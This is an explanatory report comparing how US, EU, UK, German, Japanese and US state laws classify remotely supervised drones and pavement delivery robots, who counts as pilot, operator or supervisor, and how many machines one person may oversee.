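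Section 44801 of title 49 of the US Code defines an unmanned aircraft as one operated "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft". This definition does not mention autonomy or require the aircraft to be empty. Read literally, it could include an air taxi whose passengers have no way of affecting the flight. The same section defines an "unmanned aircraft system" as the aircraft plus the communication links and control equipment that the operator needs. This implies that there is an operator but does not specify whether the operator flies the whole route by hand or presses one button.

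In aviation, "operator" usually means whoever runs the flights, often a company, which can confuse readers used to road law. EU rules for unmanned aircraft systems (UAS) distinguish the "UAS operator", which can be a company, from the "remote pilot", who is always a natural person. A contract that makes "the operator" responsible for a drone may therefore put the duty on the employer rather than the person at the screen.

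### The remote pilot in command

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published Part 107, its main rules for small commercial drones, in the Federal Register (2016). The rules cover drones that weigh less than 55 pounds, and they normally require someone to keep the aircraft in sight. Each flight must have a "remote pilot in command", who holds an FAA certificate, is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it.

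Under Part 107, someone without a certificate may fly a drone if the remote pilot in command supervises them directly and can take over at once. The remote pilot in command is legally responsible for the flight, even if they never touch the controls. The Law Commission's definition of remote driving differs in that it treats whoever steers a car as its driver.

An automated drone still needs a remote pilot in command, who must be able to direct the aircraft so that it keeps to the rules. This requirement is not among those the FAA may waive. The National Academies explain that a drone needs a control link even when its flight is "completely autonomous", by which they mean preprogrammed, with no further input from the pilot. Under FAA guidance, the pilot must be able to change the route or altitude during such a flight, or order the drone to land immediately. The pilot can do this by hand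 or by sending a command to the automation.

Under Part 107, watching the drone fleet in operation (c) is a pilot's job. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) defines a "control station" as an interface the remote pilot uses to control the flight path, and a map with a landing command fits that description about as well as a pair of thumbsticks. The distinction between remote monitoring and remote driving, which would matter under road law, makes no difference under aviation law because the person in charge is the pilot either way.

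The difficulty for operation (c) is the number of drones. Section 107.35 bars a person from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. It applies the same limit to anyone handling the controls and to a "visual observer", a helper who watches the drone in the sky. The limit applies regardless of how much work each drone requires, so without special permission the company would need twenty remote pilots in command on duty, even on a day when no drone needed any input.

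### Waivers and exemptions for several aircraft

The FAA can waive Section 107.35 if a company shows that it can fly safely under the waiver's conditions. Drone light shows depend on such waivers, and one pilot may have several hundred aircraft in the air during a performance. That number would be alarming for a delivery service, but the drones in a show follow a single rehearsed programme over an area closed to the public, and the pilot can end the whole performance at once. A ratio of aircraft to pilots can therefore mislead without a description of the flight.

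If the drones in operation (c) fly out of sight, the company would need a waiver of section 107.35 and another of the rule that keeps a drone within view. The FAA cannot grant the second waiver for carrying other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies therefore obtain air carrier certificates under Part 135, the rules for small commercial airlines and charter operators, along with exemptions from requirements that make no sense for an aircraft without a cockpit.

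These flights are outside Part 107, so the one-drone limit in section 107.35 does not apply to them. The conditions of each company's approvals set how many drones one pilot may fly. That number can differ between companies that fly similar drones, and it can change when the FAA amends an approval. Anyone classifying a delivery service should ask for the current exemption and "operations specifications", the document that lists what an air carrier may do. A company's announcement is weaker evidence, because it may describe how many drones the software can handle rather than how many the FAA allows one pilot to fly.

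The FAA has also considered *m*:*N* operations, in which several people (*m*) share a fleet of aircraft (*N*). The *ANZEN Final Report*, a test report published by the FAA, treats choosing the ratio as part of analyzing the crew's tasks, with simulations and flight tests to check the result. Sharing a fleet makes it harder to name the responsible person. If five people share sixty drones, the average is twelve each, but one of them may have thirty during a colleague's break. The records need to show who had which aircraft at each moment.

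### What Part 108 would change

Waivers and exemptions work better for a few unusual operations than for a whole industry. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine low-altitude flights beyond the visual line of sight, or too far away for the crew to watch directly (FAA, 2025). The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds, generally flying below 400 feet, and does not allow them to carry people.

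The final rule is overdue under an executive order that required it by early April 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). Congress separately gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal, which makes the statutory deadline 7 December 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the FAA sent the rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it was still there on 3 December. The roles and numbers below come from the 2025 proposal, and the final text may change any of them.

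The largest change would shift responsibility from the individual remote pilot in command to the company, as Nilsson (2025) describes in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*. The company would appoint an "operations supervisor" to be responsible for the operation's safety, its compliance with the rules and the training of its staff. A "flight coordinator" would oversee the flights. According to the FAA's fact sheet, neither would need a pilot certificate.

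Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, quotes the proposal as giving the operations supervisor "final authority". Part 107 uses the same phrase for the remote pilot in command, who has authority over one flight and must be able to direct the aircraft. The supervisor has authority over the whole operation and may be asleep when a particular drone gets into trouble, so it would be a mistake to treat the supervisor as the pilot after a crash merely because the phrase is the same.

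The flight coordinator is closer to the remote assistant in California's robotaxi rules. According to DLA Piper's (2025) later summary of public comments on the proposal, coordinators issue high-level commands through an automated system instead of controlling the aircraft directly. For example, a coordinator might tell a drone to return to base, and the drone would control its own turn, speed and descent. But the coordinator's job is broader than that of an assistant who sees a car only when it requests help, because coordinators can monitor several drones through a simplified interface.

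The FAA justifies dropping the pilot certificate by saying that it expects the drones to do most of the flying. DroneXL (2025) quotes its explanation that certification "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS and operation". The argument is reasonable for someone who cannot steer, since much of a pilot's training would be irrelevant, but it is less convincing for the decisions that person still has to make. A coordinator choosing between landing a faulty drone in a car park and sending it three miles home needs to know something about weather, batteries and other aircraft, even if the software performs either manoeuvre perfectly.

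The change would also affect what the FAA can do after a mistake. It can suspend or revoke a remote pilot's certificate, which stops that person from working as a pilot for any company. A flight coordinator would have no certificate to lose, so the FAA would have to act mainly against the company's authorisation. That puts pressure on the people who set staffing levels and buy the software. But a careless coordinator could move to another company unless the new employer checked their work history.

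### How many drones, and whether anyone must watch them

Part 108 would replace the limit of one drone per pilot with a general duty. Nilsson's summary of proposed section 108.210(b) is that a company could not assign a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely, in normal conditions and in an emergency. Nilsson adds that FAA-approved standards would determine the safe number. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

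The reference to emergencies is important because a company would prefer to calculate the number from an ordinary shift, when most drones need no intervention. However, it does not specify which emergency to plan for. A failing motor on one drone and a sudden storm that forces the whole fleet to land could lead to very different numbers.

The fixed numbers in the proposal limit the company's fleet, not the coordinator's share of it. A company with a lower-risk operation could apply for a "permit", which would cap its number of active aircraft. The table applies the limits listed by DLA Piper to a fleet of twenty.

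| Type of permit | Most active aircraft | Would it cover a fleet of twenty? |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | Yes |
| Demonstration | 50 | Yes |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | Yes |
| Civic interest (government contracts) | 25 | Yes |
| Agriculture | 10 | No; the company would need a certificate |
| Training | 10 | No, and certificates are not available |
| Recreation | 1 | No, and certificates are not available |
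| Flight test | No limit | Yes |

The permits also limit drone weight and the population density below. A delivery company with twenty drones would be under the limit of 100, but would still need an operating certificate to fly over a major city centre. A certificate brings closer FAA supervision and requires a formal safety management system.

The permit in the first row would let a company fly 100 delivery drones, but it would not by itself allow one person to watch them all. Section 108.210(b) would determine how many coordinators the company needs, so a company could comply with the fleet limit and still break the staffing rule.

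Sources appear to differ on whether every flight would need a coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists the supervisor and the coordinator as two required positions. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes that companies would designate coordinators "as needed", and Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* describes them as designated "where needed". These accounts could both be right if the rule creates both positions but requires a company to fill the coordinator position only when its operation needs someone to direct flights.

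On that reading, a sufficiently automated fleet could fly with an operations supervisor and nobody watching. Section 108.210(b) would offer little protection, because it limits only the number of aircraft assigned to a coordinator, and such a fleet would have no coordinator. Who decides that a fleet doesn't need one would therefore matter more in the final rule than the ratio of aircraft to coordinators. The arrangement may be defensible if the manufacturer or the FAA decides on the basis of tests, but a company deciding for itself would have a financial incentive to go without a coordinator.

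### The European test of intervention

Regulation 2019/947, the main EU regulation on flying drones, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". An operation is therefore not autonomous if the pilot can effectively intervene, no matter how rarely the pilot does so or how capable the software is. The US definition does not include this test.

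Under this definition, operation (c) is not autonomous, because the person at the map can order any drone to land. The flights are automatic, and the person is a remote pilot. The EU's basic aviation regulation defines that term to include someone who monitors an automatic flight while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time".

Under the two EU definitions, an operation might be neither autonomous nor have a remote pilot. If the person at the map can order a landing but cannot reroute the drone, the operation is not autonomous, because they can intervene. But it is less clear that they can "change the course", so they may not be a remote pilot either. An authority would probably accept that bringing a drone down changes its course. A company can avoid the question by also giving the person a command to reroute.

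A similar problem arises when a drone loses its radio link and flies itself home. It cannot receive commands on the way, so a literal reading of the definition would make the operation autonomous for those few minutes. The definition is better read as referring to how the company designed the operation, not to what happens during a fault. Otherwise a flight could change its legal category whenever a tall building blocked the signal.

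German road law reaches almost the opposite result. A robotaxi counts as autonomous even though its technical supervisor can switch it off, while a drone with a similar supervisor counts as automatic. A company in Munich that ran both from the same control room would have to label them differently, even if one employee had an identical stop button for each. Both labels would be correct, but a comparison of the company's safety figures for "autonomous" vehicles would leave out all the drones.

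The meaning of "autonomous" can also differ between American publications. The National Academies' explanation of control links calls a preprogrammed flight autonomous even though the pilot must remain able to act. A National Academies glossary defines an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". This definition matches the EU approach and excludes the preprogrammed flight. Since the US statute does not define the word, a contract or safety report that uses it needs to state which meaning applies.

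The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows automatic flights in all its categories of operation, but excludes autonomous ones from the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. In the "specific" category, which covers riskier flights, a company must designate a remote pilot for each flight. If the operation is autonomous, the company must instead assign somebody to each responsibility that remains when no remote pilot can control the flight, and show the authority how it has done so.

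EASA's explanation of "autonomous" differs slightly from the regulation's definition. It describes a drone that can cope with unforeseen emergencies without a pilot, which is a test of the system's capability. The two usually give the same result, but a very capable drone with a landing button would be autonomous under EASA's explanation and not under the regulation, because a pilot could still intervene. A crude drone with no means of intervention would be autonomous only under the regulation. The regulation is binding, so its definition should decide the classification.

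The definition does not specify a number of aircraft per pilot. Operation (c) takes place beyond the pilot's sight, so the company would normally need an authorisation from its national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. The authority can examine the staffing in that assessment. The UK kept the EU definition of an autonomous operation when it left, so UK law does not need a separate analysis.

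| Rules | Are the twenty drones legally autonomous? | What is the person watching them? | Can one person watch all twenty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | The rules have no such category | Remote pilot in command | Only with a waiver |
| US air carrier approvals | The statutory definition has no such category | Pilot in command | Only if the company's approvals allow it |
| Proposed US Part 108 | The drones' status does not depend on it | Flight coordinator | If that person can manage them safely, including in an emergency |
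| EU and UK | No, because the person can intervene | Remote pilot | If the authorisation allows it |

If the company removed every means of intervening, the answers would differ even more. Part 107 would not allow the flight, because it requires a pilot who can direct the aircraft. In the EU, the operation would count as autonomous, and the company would have to reassign the pilot's duties. Under Part 108, the answer would depend on when a flight needs a coordinator, which is unresolved.

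### The dispute over Part 108

*Part 108* (Huber, 2025) counts nearly 3,100 public comments on the proposal. The main argument for it is that it would let drone operations expand. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from AUVSI, the drone industry's main US association, describes the existing system as a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has allowed innovation but limited growth. To make paid deliveries under current law, for example, a company has to qualify under rules for airlines and then ask to be excused from many of them.

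Objections to the new roles come from within the industry as well as from pilots. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, opposes removing the remote pilot. It calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term and wants, at a minimum, more comprehensive training and a title that reflects operational control. A new title would not improve safety, but more training would address a real gap.

Pilot Institute compared flight coordinators with aircraft dispatchers, who plan and follow airline flights from the ground. According to DroneXL (2025), it pointed out that dispatchers must hold an FAA certificate and complete 200 hours of approved training, while the proposal contains no comparable standard test for coordinators. Pilot Institute sells training for drone pilots, so it has a commercial interest in certificates. The comparison is still good because dispatchers do not operate an aircraft's controls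 either, so the FAA cannot justify requiring no certificate for coordinators just because they do not fly.

This doesn't mean that coordinators need the same 200 hours. An airline dispatcher deals with long routes, fuel and passengers, while a coordinator may have only a few commands for a drone that weighs less than a suitcase. The proposal requires all operations staff to be trained on subjects that include the aircraft's limitations and controlled airspace. A short standard test on those subjects and on emergencies would answer much of the criticism without bringing back the requirement for a full pilot's certificate. It would also give a new employer some evidence of what a coordinator knows.

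Industry commenters also warned that the proposal's emphasis on automation and simplified interfaces would effectively rule out traditional pilot control, according to DLA Piper's summary of the comments. The proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the line of sight. Together, these changes could leave some operations with no legal way to continue. For example, an inspector who now flies a drone by hand along a power line under a waiver might be unable to get a new waiver, and the drone might depend too much on its pilot to qualify under Part 108.

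DroneXL (2025) published a proposal to fill this gap with a "human in the loop" category. It would keep a certificated remote pilot in command of low-risk flights, either under manual control or on simple preprogrammed routes. This use of the label is broader than usual in AI policy, where the pilot of a preprogrammed mapping flight would be "on the loop" because the drone does not wait for the pilot's decision before each turn. The proposal still has a sound basis, because it would let the rules for the pilot depend on what the pilot does instead of assuming that every distant drone flies itself.

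Pilots of crewed aircraft are more worried about collisions. The journalist Jack Daleo reported that groups including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association fear the proposal would increase the risk to their members. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members spray crops at heights where these drones would fly, argues in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

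They object mainly to a change in the right-of-way rules. Ryan explains that a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to a Part 108 drone. The change has exceptions near airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of a crop-duster without broadcasting equipment might have to avoid a small drone that is hard to see.

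This dispute is connected to the loss of the remote pilot. A pilot in a cockpit can look out of the window, and a remote pilot under Part 107 can look up or rely on a visual observer. A coordinator watching twenty symbols on a map can't see the surrounding airspace, so the drone's own equipment has to detect other aircraft, which is much easier if every aircraft broadcasts its position. DroneUp accepts this reasoning but opposes the FAA's proposal to give drones priority over unequipped aircraft in uncontrolled airspace. It would instead require all crewed aircraft to carry broadcasting equipment. According to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, the FAA had considered requiring this equipment for all flights below 500 feet.

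The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026 in response to the objection. Ryan adds that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. The pilots' argument is strongest on this point, because a certificate for the coordinator would do little to prevent a collision with an aircraft that neither the coordinator nor the drone can detect.

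## Classifying a delivery robot

Many US states classify small delivery robots separately, as personal delivery devices, with roughly the rights and duties of a pedestrian. The robot in operation (d), which finds its own way along the pavement while a worker steers it over awkward crossings, usually stays in this category for the whole trip. The worker's role matters more where a law requires somebody to watch the robot or be able to take control.

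### Which robots belong in the category

The Code of Virginia defines a personal delivery device as a powered device of up to 500 pounds, excluding cargo, that carries property mainly on pavements and crossings. It must be able to find its way "with or without the active control or monitoring" of a human. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) contain nearly the same phrase. Under this wording, a company can switch its staff between steering a robot and watching it without changing the robot's legal class.

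The robot's legal class determines which other rules apply to the worker who controls it. Virginia defines a driver as someone who drives or physically controls a motor vehicle. A personal delivery device is not a vehicle of any kind under Virginia law, so a worker who steers one with a joystick is not a driver. Florida regulates the location and licensing of remote human operators of cars, but that rule does not cover pavement robots. A worker in another country could therefore steer a delivery robot across a street in Miami, but could not monitor a robotaxi there.

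The phrase "with or without" is less clear for a robot that cannot move unless somebody steers it. It could mean that either way of navigating is enough, or that the robot must be capable of both. On the stricter reading, such a robot would fall outside the category and could count as an ordinary vehicle, which is not allowed on a pavement. The looser reading is more practical, but a company with such robots should ask the state to confirm it in writing.

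Pennsylvania avoids the problem by covering both kinds of operation. According to *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, guidance from the state's transport department, the driving system may allow "autonomous and/or remote operations". The City of Los Angeles similarly defines the device in its code as "automated or remotely piloted".

Under the definition in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.75.010 Definitions* (2019), a delivery robot must have automated driving technology that enables it to operate "with the support and supervision" of a remote operator. This excludes robots that only follow a joystick and robots designed to work unsupervised. The Louisiana Legislature adopted similar wording in *House Bill No. 606* (2026), which took effect on 29 May 2026.

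In 2017, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors applied the word "autonomous" to any motorised delivery device without a human operator sitting or standing on it and physically controlling it. Under this definition, a remote-controlled cart with no software would have been an "autonomous delivery device".

| Wording | Robot that a person always steers | Robot in operation (d) | Robot designed to run unwatched |
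|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia and Florida | Unclear | Included | Included |
| Pennsylvania | Included | Included | Included, but somebody must monitor it |
| Washington | Excluded | Included | Excluded, read literally |
| San Francisco, 2017 | Included | Included | Included |

### Who the "operator" is

Virginia and Florida define a "personal delivery device operator" as an entity or its agent that exercises "direct physical control" or monitoring over the robot's navigation system and operation. The operator can therefore be either the company or a worker, including a worker who only monitors the robot. The only personal requirement in Virginia's definition is that the agent be at least 16.

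Read strictly, "direct physical control" would exclude people who steer the robot through a screen, even though they are the people the definition most obviously describes. The Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices* gives a broader version that covers "active or passive" physical control or monitoring, which makes it easier to include someone who waits for an alert.

Other states define the operator as either the company or the worker. FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 75 Pa.C.S.A. Vehicles § 8511. Definitions* defines the operator as an individual employee whom the authorised company permits to "remotely control, monitor or otherwise operate" the robot. If the company hires a call centre, the call centre's staff are not the company's employees and may not qualify. Washington's definition includes agents as well as employees, so contractors are more likely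 to qualify there.

Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, the business is considered the operator when assessing whether the robot obeyed traffic law. If a worker controls the robot outside the scope of the job, the worker becomes the operator. The rule resembles Texas's treatment of the owner of an automated driving system, but it also covers misuse of the controls by a person.

LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines 2021* (2021) uses "operator" only for the company. A contract that makes "the operator" responsible for a collision could therefore make the company responsible in Los Angeles but one of its employees responsible in Philadelphia.

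Virginia, Florida, Pennsylvania, Washington and Arizona all exclude customers who order a delivery and dispatchers from their definitions of an operator, but the wording for dispatchers varies slightly. Virginia excludes someone who "only" arranges and dispatches the robot, so an employee who dispatches it and then watches it can still be the operator. Pennsylvania's exclusion leaves out "only" and, read literally, could cover an employee who sends the robot out and later steers it, though a court would be unlikely to excuse that employee from an operator's duties just because they also dispatched the robot.

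### Watching the robot and taking control

Virginia's rules on use, in the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, do not require anyone to watch the robot. The operator must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, but the law defines the operator as someone who controls or monitors the robot. Read literally, this means that a robot nobody controls or monitors has no operator, so nobody has to insure it. A court would probably treat the company as the operator anyway, since the company's details must appear on the robot. The law would be clearer if it required whoever puts the robot into service to insure it.

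Florida closes this gap by prohibiting a robot from operating on a pavement or crossing unless its operator is "actively controlling or monitoring" it (Florida Senate, *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers*, 2025). The definition of the robot doesn't depend on the human's role, so a robot that nobody is controlling or monitoring still meets the definition but cannot legally use the pavement.

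| State | Must somebody control or monitor the robot? | Must somebody be able to take control? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | No | No |
| Florida | Yes, "actively" | Not expressly |
| Washington | Yes | Not expressly |
| Pennsylvania, phase 1 | Yes, from within 30 feet and in sight | Yes, by remote control |
| Pennsylvania, phase 2 | Yes, remotely | Yes |
| Georgia | Yes | Yes, at any point while it operates |
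| Arizona | No, but an agent must be capable of monitoring or control | Not if the agent can monitor |

None of these rules limits how many robots one person may monitor. Georgia comes closest to suggesting a limit. Counsel Stack's *Monitoring of personal delivery devices; general liability coverage* quotes a requirement for monitoring by "an individual" who can exercise control. Each robot therefore needs such a person, so a company should be able to name the individual watching each one, but the requirement does not stop one person from watching several.

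Cities that limit delivery robots usually cap the number each company can run. Smart Cities Dive reported that San Francisco's 2017 ordinance allowed three robots per company and nine in the whole city, and required a human operator within 30 feet. An operator that close could hardly supervise many robots, so the distance rule probably restricted staffing more than the caps did.

In Pennsylvania, a new company normally starts in phase 1, a test period in which a worker stays within the same 30 feet of the robot, and can move to remote monitoring in phase 2. PennDOT's guidance describes the change as automatic after 180 days, but the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, allows the department to authorise phase 2 in writing once it has found the operation safe. The statute also bars the department from keeping a company in phase 1 for more than 180 days unless the company agrees. A company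 is safer getting written authorisation than assuming that phase 2 starts automatically. In October 2025 the department listed the robot company Avride in phase 1 in State College and phase 2 in Philadelphia, so one company's staff can work under different rules in different cities.

### Operation (d), minute by minute

Suppose the robot leaves a restaurant at 12:00, navigating by itself while a worker watches it on a screen. At 12:04 it reaches a crossing, and the worker steers it into the road. At 12:05, when it is halfway across, the connection drops. The table shows who the operator is at each moment on a literal reading.

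| State | 12:00, robot navigates alone | 12:04, worker steers | 12:05, link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Company or worker | Company or worker | Nobody |
| Florida | Company or worker | Company or worker | Nobody |
| Washington | Worker | Worker | Doubtful |
| Pennsylvania, phase 2 | Worker | Worker | Worker |
| Arizona | Company | Company | Company |

At noon, the robot has to obey pedestrian signals and stay under the pavement speed limit. Washington limits its speed to 6 mph, Virginia and Florida to 10 mph, and Pennsylvania to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. In Florida and Pennsylvania, it must also give way to people on foot. If the worker were not watching then, the trip would be legal in Virginia, and in Arizona if the worker could start watching or take control. Florida, Washington, Pennsylvania and Georgia require actual control or monitoring.

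The worker's legal position changes very little at 12:04, when they start doing what a remote driver does on the road. No state in the table gives them a new title. Pennsylvania requires them to hold a valid driving licence from a US authority for monitoring as well as steering, but does not require them to be in the United States.

States differ on who is responsible when a remote worker steers a robot against a red signal. Washington sends the notice of infraction within 14 days to an agent the company has registered in the state, according to FindLaw. The agent is responsible for the infraction, but it does not go on the agent's driving record. Arizona holds the company responsible as the operator. Pennsylvania puts the duties on both the company and its operators, so a worker there has more reason to keep a record of what the screen showed.

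The link failure causes the most trouble for definitions based on what somebody is doing. Virginia's and Florida's definitions require somebody to be controlling or monitoring the robot, and at that moment nobody is. Washington's operator must have "the capability to control or monitor" the robot, which the worker has lost, at least for now. Pennsylvania's definition depends on the company's permission to do the job, and Arizona's on the business, so a mast failure doesn't affect either. These two are better models for a new law, because somebody should still be responsible when something goes wrong.

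In Florida, a robot may not operate on a crossing without control or monitoring, which suggests that it should stop if it has neither, but it must also not unreasonably interfere with traffic, which suggests that it should keep going. The conflict is sharper under the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 986*, signed in May 2026, which requires a robot on a crossing to travel at between 3.5 feet per second and 7 mph. An unmonitored robot in Georgia would break the rule on continuous monitoring if it kept moving and the minimum speed if it stopped.

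At that minimum speed, a 12-metre crossing takes about 11 seconds, so even a short loss of connection can last for much of it. The safest plan is to check the connection before the robot leaves the kerb and to decide in advance, for each crossing, whether the robot will finish on its own or go back if the connection drops. Finishing alone is not always safe, because the company chose to have a person steer where the crossing is difficult for the robot. A route is a poor choice if it includes a crossing where the robot can neither finish nor go back without help.

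Regulators could resolve the legal conflict by allowing a robot that loses its link to leave the road at low speed and then wait on the pavement. The rule would need a time limit, for the same reason that Bitkom's proposal on brief interruptions in Germany would need one.

If the robot hits somebody, the company still has duties after the link returns. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.75.020 Operation* gives the company 48 hours to report an injury, or property damage above a set threshold, to the local police. A Pennsylvania permit application must include a procedure for clearing a disabled robot from the road and for exchanging insurance details within 24 hours, according to Justia's *Section 8514* (2020). The application must also explain how a police officer can stop or disable the robot, which is useful when the company cannot reach it.

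### Steering all the time or only for exceptions

Some companies have used remote staff to drive their delivery robots. The Austin Monitor's *Mobility committee hears the case for remotely piloted delivery robots* (2022) reports that employees piloted the robots through cameras with a 360-degree view. In Los Angeles, a caption in LAist's *More Delivery Robots Are Coming To LA Streets* describes a Coco robot in 2021 as "human remote-controlled". Coco has since invested in automation, so the caption is evidence only of how the company started.

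Starship Technologies describes the opposite arrangement, in which its robots drive themselves for nearly all of a trip and a remote worker helps when a robot cannot continue. This is closer to operation (b), the robotaxi that requests advice, except that the worker may also steer the robot.

Florida's monitoring rule is easier to meet for a company whose workers steer the robot all the time than for one whose workers step in only when alerted. A worker with a joystick is plainly "actively controlling" the robot, but one who sees nothing until an alert arrives may not be actively monitoring it. The second company could argue that its software monitors the robot constantly and alerts a person when needed, and Maryland's "passive" monitoring might cover that. Florida's wording supports this argument less, so the company would be legally safer with a live display and a named worker for each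 robot.

Washington's definition has the reverse effect, because a robot that always needs steering lacks the required automation. A company with remotely steered robots could therefore easily meet Florida's condition but fall outside Washington's category, while a company with highly automated robots might have the opposite problem.

In late December 2024, a Waymo car in Los Angeles hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at low speed as the robot was trying to get from the road onto the kerb. Serve said a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as was normal for its robots at junctions. For an investigator, that makes what the supervisor could see, the commands they sent and any delay at least as important as the robot's software. Remote control does not change the robot's class under the city's code, which covers both automated and remotely piloted devices. The city can act against the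 company's permit in either case.

An earlier Georgia bill, *HB 1009*, goes further in making control irrelevant. Under the Senate committee version, the owner of a badly parked robot is "deemed to be in control" of it and receives any citation, and nobody has to prove who was actually in control. This is a sensible rule for a blocked pavement, because a person in a wheelchair needs the robot moved and can't know whether a worker or the software left it there. It would be a poor basis for blaming an individual worker for an injury.

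Georgia's 2026 law raised the pavement speed limit from 4 to 7 mph but did not change the monitoring rule. A worker monitoring a robot now has less time to notice a problem, since a robot at 7 mph covers about 3.1 metres each second instead of 1.8.

### Japan's remotely operated small vehicles

Japan has had a national category for these robots since 1 April 2023. A "remotely operated small vehicle" can be up to 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, can travel at up to 6 km/h, and must have an emergency stop device. It follows the rules for pedestrians. The company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before operating one, but does not need the permission that Japan requires for driverless cars.

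In Japan, the category depends on whether a person can operate the vehicle remotely, so the definition includes the human, as it does in Washington. Under the Road Traffic Act, remote operation includes the use of on-board equipment that automatically controls the vehicle to prevent a collision. A robot that brakes for a pedestrian by itself can therefore still be under remote operation, with the remote person as its operator. This answers Oxbotica's argument about cars, by which electronics between the person and the brakes would make every driver an adviser.

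That person must use the controls reliably and choose a speed and method that do not endanger others. This duty is easy to apply to the crossing at 12:04. It is harder to apply at noon, when the robot is choosing its own way and the worker mainly watches, and harder still when the link drops. The Act does not set a number of robots per person, so a company that wants one worker to look after several must show that each robot is still meaningfully under remote operation.

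### The European Union's supervisor

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers the design and construction of machinery sold in the EU. It excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules, but a slow delivery robot with no seat normally falls outside those rules and so counts as machinery. Meeting the regulation does not entitle the robot to use the pavement, which remains a matter for national and local law.

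Annex III defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as machinery with a mode in which it performs its essential safety functions within its area without permanent interaction from an operator. A "supervisor" is the person responsible for supervising it. The "supervisory function" is remote surveillance, which need not be constant, through a device that receives information and alerts and sends a limited set of commands. CEMA, the European farm machinery industry's association, similarly describes a person who monitors the robot in autonomous mode and can stop and restart it, in *The new Machinery Regulation is published*.

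The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. A worker who steers the robot across a road on an ordinary delivery is a "driver", a term that in Annex III includes an operator who guides a machine by remote control. In operation (d), the worker is therefore a supervisor at 12:00 and a driver at 12:04.

The link failure raises the same difficulty as in Georgia. An autonomous machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive, and a remotely controlled machine must generally stop by itself when its driver loses control. But the failure of a wireless connection must not create a hazardous situation, and a robot that stops in the middle of a road may create one. The manufacturer has to address this in its risk assessment, which for a pavement robot should consider where the robot will stop as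 well as how quickly.

A company that builds robots and puts them into service for its own use counts as their manufacturer under the regulation, so the design duties apply even if it never sells one. If sensor data controls a robot's safety-related operations, the robot's technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits and how the company tested it. This requirement covers "sensor-fed, remotely-driven, or autonomous" machinery, so it again applies regardless of the degree of human control.

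The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that robots already lawfully on the market under the older Machinery Directive can stay there, so robots with and without the new supervisory function may operate on the same pavements for years. The regulation does not limit how many machines one person can supervise, but it requires that the supervisor receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and warnings of dangers that need intervention. A company that assigns one supervisor to many robots therefore has to show that the alerts still work when several robots need help at once.

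## Working out how many machines one person can supervise

Most of the laws described so far don't set how many machines one person may supervise. They leave the company, or an authority that approves its plans, to work out the number. People usually quote a ratio of machines to staff. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, which is about 43 cars per agent.

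A ratio like this doesn't distinguish between machines that a person watches continuously and machines that request help when they need it. One person may easily be able to handle occasional requests from 43 or more cars, though nobody could watch that many properly.

### Watching and answering

If each agent had to watch 43 cars and divided their attention equally, each car would get about 1.4 seconds per minute. A car going 30 mph would travel nearly 800 metres between looks.

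The number of machines one person can watch continuously is roughly limited to the time available to notice a problem divided by the time each look takes. If, for example, a person must notice a hazard within ten seconds and each look takes two seconds, they can watch five machines, with no time left to respond. A person watching the twenty drones in operation (c) can give each one three seconds a minute. That may be enough to notice a drone drifting slowly off its route, but not one about to hit a helicopter.

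In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo explained that each of its agents instead answers one request and then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next, which can come from any car. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the 70 agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, which could wrongly suggest that each agent is assigned about 43 cars.

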